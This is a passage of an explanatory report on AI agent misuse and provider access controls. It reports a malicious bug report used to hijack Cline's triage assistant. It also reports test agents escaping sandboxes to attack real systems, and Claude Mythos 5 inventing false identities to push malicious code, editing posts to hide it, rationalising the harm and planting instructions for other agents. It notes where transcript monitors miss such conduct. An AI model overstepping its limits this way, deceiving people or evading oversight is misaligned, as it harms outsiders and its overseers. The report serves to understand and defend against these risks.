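An incident involving Cline, another coding agent, was closer to a true hijacking. Its developers used an AI assistant to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. The security researcher Adnan Khan warned them that an attacker could take control of the assistant by submitting a malicious report. According to Khan, someone else then used this weakness to obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. On 17 February the intruder published an unauthorised version that also installed OpenClaw. About 4,000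 people downloaded it in the eight hours before the developers withdrew it. It did little damage because it installed the ordinary OpenClaw, but the intruder could have added a more harmful program.

### Tests that reached real people

The most thoroughly studied cases of overreach come from companies and institutes testing how well models could attack computer systems. In a common test, the agent has to find data that the testers have hidden on a simulated network. This goal is harmless, and the agent should be able to reach it without affecting anyone outside the test.

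Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The first incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The incidents went unnoticed for months, even though Anthropic had complete records of what its models did. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the two affected organisations it had reached by then had not detected anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The search missed the January incident, in which a model broke into a third party's system. Anthropic found it in August, up to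 seven months later, while preparing transcripts for outside reviewers. It then scanned some 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

In a similar incident in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports that the incident lasted more than four days and that the models also compromised accounts on four other services.

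#### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had its own incident. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

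In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected customers, took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in 1 of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to solve the challenge through a real open-source project. It submitted malicious code, looked up the project's maintainers, and created several false identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases people had only narrowly prevented it by being alert.

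AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security staff noticed during general monitoring that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. The staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

The agent also left instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read and follow them, and it posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents in the test found these messages and used the accounts it had left behind. The 10 runs were therefore not independent, so the share of runs with harmful actions is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take such actions on its own.

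#### Why it attacked

Mythos 5 had called the maintainers "personas", which suggested that it took them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run from just before the attack. They gave the model a summary of its work so far, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and simulated the results of whatever it did next. They also asked it directly whether attacking would be acceptable.

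With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But it attacked in every replay the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. The ban was in the summary, where it may affect a model less than an instruction from the user would.

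This is direct evidence for Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's doubt that a model's answers predict what it does as an agent, and it also counts against the idea that the attack was an innocent mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its actions with poor arguments, for example that a project containing instructions for an AI coding tool must have an AI as its maintainer. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the task continue.

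Other models behaved similarly, though it is less clear how often. In AISI's replays, five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI frequently attacked after stating that doing so would cause harm. In Anthropic's separate analysis, summarised by Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. The two teams' replays differed in design, so neither result refutes the other. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in AISI's replays, but its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be being tested, so it may be less safe in real use than it appeared.

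The incident does not show how an office agent, such as one that manages a calendar, would behave, because these agents were assigned to break into a network. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within its intended limits. But some agents crossed those limits even when they had everything they needed, and difficult tasks, missing prohibitions and faulty instructions are also common in ordinary work.

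### The attacks of autumn 2026

Until the summer of 2026, most public reports of AI-run attacks described single cases that an AI company had found. In the autumn, government agencies began to report a general rise in such attacks. Much of the rise involved ARTEX, a free scaffold that uses a language model for penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into their own systems to find weaknesses, but which works just as well on other people's systems.

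The FBI issued an alert on 13 November about ARTEX, which criminals and state-backed hackers had used since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare and other sectors. They had sometimes gained privileged access to a victim's systems in under three hours. According to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026), researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November. Some of these may belong to security staff using the program as intended, and the count excludes panels that attackers have hidden.

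An attack on a South Korean financial institution exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people, according to the FBI alert cited in Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*. In October, after an attack on customers of the backup service ConnectWise, intruders tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 other organisations. The FBI did not disclose how many of these attempts succeeded.

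Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that it had seen a marked increase in such attacks since September, and that some had disabled services or breached systems. It found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports the NCSC's explanation that agents can now find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years. The attackers combined free scaffolds with cheap open-weight models or with API access from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

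In a second, broader warning on 5 December, the FBI said hackers had used AI tools since at least October to carry out several stages of their attacks with limited human involvement, and had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* linked the warning to recent breaches of an unclassified CIA system, the FBI's own database of warrants and background checks, and systems at the Agriculture Department. The New York Times had reported that officials increasingly suspected hackers linked to China of using ARTEX in these breaches. The US agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it.

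These warnings are stronger evidence than a single company's report in one respect, because two governments learned of the rise from victims rather than from one provider's logs. But victims usually can't tell how much of an attack a person directed, or which model the attackers used. Neither agency has published a count that separates attacks by agents from all others, so the size of the rise is uncertain, though it is clear that there was one. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* cites the NCSC's annual report, which says the agency handled 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, but that year ended just before the increase began.

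### Which cases a provider could have stopped

A model's provider could have intervened in some of these cases but not others, depending mainly on what it could have seen in its own records at the time.

| Case | What the provider could see | When it could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT, 2023 | The goal, repeated in every request | At the first request |
| Data extortion, 2025 | A claim of authorised testing, followed by theft and ransom notes | During the first thefts, and at the latest at the first ransom note |
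| Espionage, 2025 | Many small tasks that looked legitimate, in unusual numbers | Once the pattern was clear, which was after some breaches |
| Matplotlib blog post, 2026 | Part of the work, since the agent used several providers | Possibly when the agent drafted the attack on Shambaugh |
| Yue's inbox, 2026 | Requests to delete a customer's own email | At no clear point |
| AISI's test, 2026 | An attack on a real project, with the filters switched off | Possibly at the malicious code, with the filters on |
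| Autumn attacks, 2026 | Nothing if the model was open-weight, or a reseller's account | Never for open-weight models, and on detecting the resale for the rest |

ChaosGPT would have been the easiest to stop because AutoGPT put the goal into every prompt. A competent attacker avoids this, as the espionage group did by keeping the overall plan in its scaffold. Anthropic could detect the group's operation only from the number and persistence of its requests, a pattern that takes time to emerge. A provider that relies on such patterns will usually catch a campaign after it has begun, although it can still protect later victims. Anthropic's records also helped it warn organisations that had been attacked. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody could have used its logs to do this.

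Overreach is harder to detect because the agent may describe its actions as legitimate. Järviniemi and colleagues noted that the monitor Anthropic uses to review transcripts would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's reasoning made the actions seem acceptable. In Yue's case, even a perfect monitor would have found little wrong, since people do ask agents to delete their email and the instruction that made the deletion wrong was no longer in the text.

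In several cases someone other than the provider was in a better position to act. AISI could have restricted which sites its agents could reach, and has since decided to do so. A volunteer maintainer stopped the malicious code; Anthropic's filters were off, and it is unclear whether they would have caught it. Most victims of the autumn attacks could have closed the weaknesses themselves, because the weaknesses were old. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, blamed vulnerabilities that had been "tolerated for far too long".

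To prevent the two 2025 campaigns entirely, a provider would have had to refuse the attackers access from the start. The extortionist and the espionage group both had working accounts and claimed to be security testers, and real testers have good reasons to make the same requests. Anthropic apparently learned who the attackers were only from what they did with Claude.

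## Deciding who may use an API

To keep out customers like the extortionist and the espionage group, a provider has to judge them before it has seen any of their requests. Admission to an API can involve six steps. The customer applies, and the provider checks who they are, approves a use, and switches on certain models and features. The provider may later review the account or close it. Many customers go through only some of these steps.

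Suppose a company applies for access to build a chatbot for a furniture shop. The provider issues an API key, a secret string of characters that the company's software sends with every request. The provider can use the key to identify which account to bill, but not which person or program is using it. If someone at the company pastes the same key into AutoGPT, the provider receives those requests through the account it approved for the chatbot.

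| Step | What the provider can learn | What it cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Application | How the applicants describe themselves and their plans | Whether the description is true |
| Identity check | That a real person or registered company holds the account | What they intend, and who else will use the account |
| Permitted use | How a product works on the day of the review | Later changes, and other programs that use the same key |
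| Granted features | Which models and tools the account can reach | What tools the customer's own software adds |
| Review | What has passed through the API | Plans kept in the scaffold, and work done with other models |
| Revocation | Whether requests from that account stop | Whether the same people return under another name |

### OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications

OpenAI once tried to approve applications as well as customers. When it opened its first API in June 2020 to sell access to GPT-3, developers had to request a place in a private beta. An application also had to pass a production review before it could go live. OpenAI considered whether it supported that kind of use, how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it, and what the developer would do about misuse. According to OpenAI's form, applicants typically got an approval, a refusal or further questions within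 two business days.

An application was open-ended if its users could easily generate large amounts of text from any prompt they liked. A general chatbot was open-ended, unlike a program that turned a sofa's measurements into two lines of catalogue copy. OpenAI regarded open-ended applications as especially easy to misuse, and suggested making them safer by keeping a human in the loop, limiting the topics or the length of the text, or restricting who could use them. On its developer forum, someone asked in *Is it allowed if I use the API* whether an open-ended conversational AI was allowed. The answer was no, because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it or rely on it for medical or legal advice. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it did not permit tweet generators. OpenAI would probably not have approved AutoGPT, which took any goal, needed no human in the loop and had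 a command for sending tweets.

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. It needed the revenue, most organisations could not afford to run such a large model, and it could change or withdraw access if people found harmful uses. Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, generalised the last idea in *Structured Access* (2022). Under structured access, people use a model without ever possessing it. The developer tries to block dangerous uses while allowing safe ones, and to stop users from removing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. Shevlane thought this worked best when the model stayed on the developer's computers. That protects the model from modification, but users can build a scaffold on their own side of the API without modifying the model.

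OpenAI soon eased its restrictions. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and tens of thousands of developers were building on the API, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). On 18 November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries. It credited better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free content filter, but still reviewed applications before launch.

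OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) adds that the company ended the waiting list once it had more confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. By then it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes it had not expected to be common. It had prepared for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had capped output length to prevent long misleading articles, but a pilot study found that the cap had little effect on violations. This experience supported monitoring what customers did over trying to predict it.

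OpenAI ended its review of applications in stages. The change log in its *Usage policies* (2026) records that from 25 October 2022 developers could launch as soon as they submitted an application, without waiting for approval. They had to follow the rules and, as an OpenAI registration form specified, send an identifier for each end user. On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI stopped requiring registration. In March 2023, when it began selling access to ChatGPT's model, OpenAI said that better automated monitoring had allowed it to remove the review. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* quoted another reason, that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved".

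A high approval rate is only weak evidence that OpenAI's review achieved nothing, because developers who knew the rules may have changed their designs or never applied. It does suggest that OpenAI spent most of its effort on harmless applications.

The old rules would probably have stopped AgentGPT, a public website where anyone could type in a goal. AutoGPT is a harder case because Richards published code that each user ran on their own computer with their own key, so there was no single product to submit for review. Someone experimenting at home might not have counted as launching an application. The waiting list would probably have slowed AutoGPT's spread more than the review would have, because fewer people would have had keys.

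### What providers check now

Location is the broadest test. OpenAI publishes a list of countries and territories where it supports the API, and may block customers who use it or offer access to it anywhere else. In September 2025, Anthropic added an ownership test that barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China. A Chinese firm therefore could not get access by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. Neither test measures intent, either in the customers it excludes or in those it admits.

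OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations using its API in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), an organisation could unlock advanced models if someone presented a government ID on its behalf. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now lists two kinds of check, and OpenAI may require either or both. For identity verification, a person photographs an original, unexpired ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. For business verification, a company gives its legal name, its address and, if OpenAI asks, a registration number and official documents. OpenAI may compare these details with public records. Customers who fail verification keep the access they already had.

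Most developers no longer need OpenAI's approval for what they build. Its rules, in effect since 20 November 2026, require advance approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, but not for ordinary applications that use a model for their features. The rules also forbid automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as credit, housing and medicine. This restricts agents, but OpenAI does not inspect each application for compliance before launch.

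### Trusted access for cybersecurity

Providers still check users more closely where a model could do unusual damage. Security staff often make requests that look exactly like an attacker's, so OpenAI and Anthropic relax their safeguards for people who can show that they do security work.

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that the company should not decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves",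 and favoured objective criteria such as identity checks. It also warned that OpenAI might limit access through third-party platforms, where the company could see less about who was using its models and why.

In August OpenAI set up two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue gave customers GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity guardrails that OpenAI normally places around it, and Daybreak Red gave them a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5 per cent of requests for advanced work, such as chaining several weaknesses into one attack, while the Blue version responded to 2 per cent and GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95 per cent. Admission to Blue therefore made almost no difference for such work, presumably because GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still led it to refuse.

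Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
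| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access must provide a physical photo ID, a description of their security work, and possibly a live selfie. Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply a recent report, work contract or client reference. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test beforehand. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. Anthropic prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier, and can withdraw access at any time.

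This is a sensible response to the 2025 campaigns, in which the attackers told Claude that they were authorised testers. A firm now has to support that claim with evidence Anthropic can check. But Anthropic still relies on the firm's word that each target has agreed to the test. Attackers can also skip the programme and try to get past the ordinary safeguards with small, innocent-looking tasks, as the espionage group did.

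### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. The general-purpose model had proved exceptionally good at finding security flaws. According to *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave access for defensive work to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

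By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the existing group of roughly 50. It chose those whose software would cause the most harm if attacked. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic did not present this arrangement as permanent. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

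A week later Anthropic released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described it as a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological uses. Customers who already had Mythos Preview received Mythos 5.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government appeared to be worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic thought the finding too minor to justify a recall. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. The Free Press Journal attributed this to the order taking effect immediately and Anthropic having no reliable way to block only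 foreign nationals. Knowing which companies were its customers would not have been enough, because that does not reveal the nationality of each employee who uses the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

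The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

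Anthropic has since moved from restricting Mythos itself to mainly restricting certain uses. *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, and that Fable has safeguards to block or limit risky work. In April, only about 50 organisations could use Mythos-class models. In October, individual researchers could apply for them through Defense Access, although the riskiest techniques still require a higher tier.

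### The case for and against identity checks

One argument for checking identities is deterrence. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., 2023), an OpenAI white paper, suggests that people would be less likely to cause harm with an agent if others could trace it to them. It proposes giving each agent an identifier linked to the person responsible, which a bank, for example, could demand before a transaction. It acknowledges that this would not help someone whose attacker used an agent to develop an exploit, because the victim never gets a chance to ask for the identifier. A provider's records may help in that case, if investigators can connect the attack to an account and the account to a verified person.

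Identity checks also make revocation more effective. Without them, someone who loses an account may need only a new email address and payment card to open another. Where OpenAI requires verification, they would also need somebody else's ID, because OpenAI limits each person to one account or organisation.

Determined attackers can get an approved account. They can forge documents, pay a real person to complete the check, set up a company, or steal a key from a customer who has already passed. A state-backed group has the money and staff for this, but a lone criminal may not, so the checks probably deter lone criminals much more. The checks also make approved accounts more valuable to steal. Techzine cited a warning from Justin Beals, founder of the security firm Strike Graph, that organisations with access to powerful cyber models could become targets. Anthropic reduces the value of a stolen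 key by requiring members of its cybersecurity programme to replace keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

Much of the burden of verification falls on honest users. In the OpenAI forum thread *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, an independent developer described submitting an ID and a selfie and seeing a message that the check had succeeded, then finding the status "Identity rejected" and no way to retry. In another thread, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a user could not complete verification because the software had apparently misread the language of a document, and support staff could not reset the check. Two complaints don't show how common such errors are, but under OpenAI's current rules, staff still cannot override a result or give further details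 about it, and OpenAI does not guarantee a retry. A large company may be able to have another employee verify, but a person working alone cannot. Anthropic's requirements for Red Team Access similarly favour established firms over a skilled tester who started a business last month.

The checks also create a sensitive record. Anthropic requires members of its cybersecurity programme to let it keep their data, with some exceptions, to look for misuse. A researcher who investigates government spyware might reasonably hesitate to give one company a passport and a log of their questions, since a government could demand them. Shavit and colleagues feared surveillance, so they wanted identification to stay optional in many settings, with third parties allowed to require it where the stakes were high.

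Providers now follow roughly this pattern. It suits specialist security work, where honest applicants often have credentials that a provider can check, and those who fail the check lose only the extra capability. It does little to control ordinary agents, because anyone can build them with generally available models.

### Approving a customer and approving its programs

Shavit and colleagues distinguished the developer of a model from the deployer, who builds and runs the software around it, and from the user, who gives that software a goal. A provider deciding whether to grant API access usually checks only the account holder. For a commercial application, the account holder is the deployer, and the provider may know nothing about the users. With AutoGPT, the account holder was the user, who ran a scaffold that someone else had written.

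Anthropic's cybersecurity programme partly addresses this problem by approving products separately from customers. By default, approval covers only work on the customer's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients must register each service and explain how it runs and who operates the model. Anthropic accepts services whose staff review the results before clients see them, and defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let users prompt the model. This is similar to the open-endedness test that OpenAI applied to GPT-3, but it applies to far fewer customers.

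Separate approval for products does not cover scaffolds that an approved team writes for its own use. A team admitted in October can write a new scaffold in November, connect it to more tools and let it run overnight, and the programme's published terms do not require another application. Red Team Access does require controls on outbound network traffic. These controls could contain an agent that nobody at Anthropic has reviewed, and they might have prevented some of the harm in AISI's test.

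Reviewing every scaffold would take far more staff. If a thorough review takes 20 hours, reviewing 200 partners would take 4,000 hours, or about two people's work for a year. Reviewing a million developers would take 20 million hours, or more than 11,000 people for a year, and many developers would change their programs the following week. Cutting each review to 15 minutes would reduce this to about 140 people, but 15 minutes is hardly enough to understand an unfamiliar program. Even with its programme at its present size, Anthropic is taking longer than its two-week target to decide on Red Team Access because demand is high.

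The number of mistakes also grows with the number of applicants. Suppose one developer in 1,000 is malicious, and a provider refuses 90 per cent of the malicious ones and 2 per cent of the honest ones. Out of a million applicants, it would refuse 900 malicious developers, admit 100, and turn away almost 20,000 honest ones. Project Glasswing largely avoided this problem because Anthropic could choose a few well-known organisations. A provider that sells to the public has to answer every applicant, and if it relaxes its review to refuse fewer honest developers, it will probably admit more malicious ones too.

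## Detecting and limiting agents at the API

Providers mostly admit customers and then monitor their requests, because reviewing every scaffold in advance would take too many people. They can slow, restrict or close an account that worries them. How well this works depends on how much of an agent's work they can see.

### What a provider sees

When a small wholesaler uses a scaffold for its bookkeeping, each API request contains standing instructions, definitions of tools such as `read_email`, `look_up_customer` and `send_email`, and a record of the job so far, including the results of earlier tool calls. The provider also knows when the request arrived, how long it was, which key and internet address it came from, and who pays the bill.

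The provider doesn't see the code that carries out the tool calls. When the model returns `send_email`, the scaffold may send the message, save it as a draft for the bookkeeper or ignore it. The next request may report that the email went out, but whoever wrote the scaffold controls that report. AISI's researchers relied on this when they replayed Mythos 5's attack with simulated results. A criminal could likewise insert a message in which the victim appears to consent. The provider also doesn't see any work that the scaffold sends to another company's model, as the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh apparently did.

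The user's purpose can be just as hard to see. Suppose a fraudster breaks into the wholesaler's mailbox and uses a scaffold to find the customers who owe the most and email them new bank details. A firm that had really changed banks would use the same three tools to send much the same emails to the same customers. The fraudster has no right to use the mailbox, but that may not be apparent from any of the requests. An account in one country that handles mail for a firm in another might look suspicious, but many honest firms use bookkeepers abroad.

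### Recognising automated use

It is much easier to tell that a program is sending the requests. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) estimated that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands. A program can also work through the night and respond within a fraction of a second. An agent's requests usually share a long opening, and each one adds a little more text at the end. Many include tool definitions, and popular scaffolds come with standard instructions that a provider can search for.

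None of these signs is conclusive. A program that translates a furniture catalogue may send thousands of requests without being an agent, and an agent that books one trip may send only a few dozen. A scaffold's author can also add random pauses or reword the standard instructions to make an agent harder to detect.

Detecting automation on an API achieves little, because APIs exist for programs to use. The provider would have to distinguish agents from other software, and then harmful agents from useful ones. Automation matters more on a consumer subscription, because the provider sets the price assuming that a person is typing. In 2026 Anthropic restricted the use of its subscriptions in other developers' scaffolds, the clearest case of a provider trying to control how people connect its models to agents.

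### The dispute over OpenCode and OpenClaw

Anthropic's API customers pay for each token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word. Its subscribers pay a flat monthly fee to use Claude up to certain limits. In early 2026, the fee was about $20 for the Pro plan and $100 or $200 for the Max plans. Subscriptions include Claude Code, which receives a credential when a subscriber signs in and sends it with every request.

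By late 2025, OpenCode, Cline and other outside scaffolds were using the same credentials and sending request headers that Anthropic's servers accepted as Claude Code's, according to the newsletter article *Escape Velocity*. This saved their users money, since tokens on the most expensive subscription cost roughly a fifth of the API price, according to 12 Grams of Carbon's *Anthropic Did Not Make a Mistake in Cutting Off Third-party Clients*.

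#### The January block and the February terms

On 9 January 2026, Anthropic's servers began rejecting subscription credentials from any program other than Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, who worked on Claude Code, said outside scaffolds caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic could not diagnose, as VentureBeat reported. Users often blamed the model for these faults. Many developers thought the real reason was cost, since an agent could work all night for a flat fee.

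Anthropic's abuse filters also automatically banned some subscribers, which Shihipar acknowledged was a mistake. He said Anthropic had lifted all the bans it knew of and that the API remained the supported way to connect other tools, according to PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non-official Claude API connections* (2026).

The block did not separate agents from chat, because Claude Code is itself a scaffold. VentureBeat attributed part of Claude Code's popularity that winter to a plugin called Ralph Wiggum, which kept returning errors to Claude until the code passed its tests. Subscribers could still run a loop like this in Claude Code, but not in OpenCode.

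OpenCode's developers responded within days by releasing a version that worked with ChatGPT subscriptions and starting their own $200 plan, which reportedly provided access to Claude through a business API. *Escape Velocity* counted 18,000 new GitHub stars for OpenCode in the two weeks after the block.

Anthropic added the restriction to its published terms on 19 February. AlternativeTo's *Anthropic officially bans using subscription authentication for third-party Claude use* reported that developers had to use API keys and could no longer offer a Claude login in their products. After an outcry, Anthropic said nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*. That statement was confusing but defensible, because Anthropic had already been enforcing the rule on its servers for six weeks.

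#### The April cut-off

PiunikaWeb listed Clawdbot, as OpenClaw was originally called, among the programs that stopped working in January. But the January checks evidently did not keep it out, because by April so many subscribers were running OpenClaw on their plans that Anthropic acted again.

From 4 April, Claude subscriptions no longer covered OpenClaw, and Anthropic said it would soon extend the rule to all outside scaffolds. In an email to business customers, reproduced in *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, the company said these tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that Anthropic had not designed subscriptions for such use and was giving priority to customers of its own products and API.

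Part of the strain came from the way scaffolds build their prompts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) explained that Anthropic's own tools use prompt caching to reuse text the model has already processed, whereas many outside tools did this poorly. If a task takes 50 rounds, starting with a 10,000-token request, and each later request repeats the previous one and adds 1,000 tokens, the requests contain 1,725,000 tokens in total, but only 59,000 are new. If the scaffold puts the current time at the top of every prompt, the opening never matches the stored text, and the provider has to process all 1,725,000.

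Estimates of the cost varied widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) estimated that one OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at API prices, which is probably far above typical use. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, a self-described demanding user reported costs of $25 to $50 a day. That would still be $750 to $1,500 a month, about four to eight times the price of the most expensive plan.

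Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, had joined OpenAI in February. He and the investor Dave Morin tried to talk Anthropic out of the change but only delayed it by a week. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed scaffold and then locking out open source. The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026) also reported Cherny's reply that the reasons were "more about engineering constraints" and that he had just submitted code to improve OpenClaw's caching. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026), Steinberger called the decision sad for the ecosystem but credited Cherny with softening its impact.

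Cherny's explanation is credible, because a company that wanted to get rid of OpenClaw would be unlikely to help make it cheaper to run. But the change also favoured Anthropic's scaffold over one whose creator now worked for a competitor, so both men could be right.

Subscribers could pay to run OpenClaw throughout, either with an API key or by keeping their Claude login and buying "extra usage" on top of their plan. Anthropic gave each subscriber a one-time credit worth a month's fee, which they could spend in outside products, according to its *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026).

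#### Changes after April

In mid-May Anthropic announced another system, which would start on 15 June. Subscribers would get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for automated use, which would be charged at API prices. The credit would cover outside scaffolds, Anthropic's Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and `claude -p`, a command that lets another program run Claude Code without a person at the keyboard. Heavy users regarded this as a cut. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, estimated that subscriptions had given them 15 to 30 times as much agent use as the same money would buy through the API.

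Anthropic paused the plan before it took effect. Competition and Anthropic's planned stock-market listing probably contributed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026). The article also noted that since April, subscribers had still been able to run OpenClaw on their plans by having it operate Claude Code. The May plan would have closed this route, but the pause left it open. Direct connections remained restricted. In July, a blogger who signed in to another scaffold, Pi, with a Claude subscription was warned that this use would be billed per token, according to Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026).

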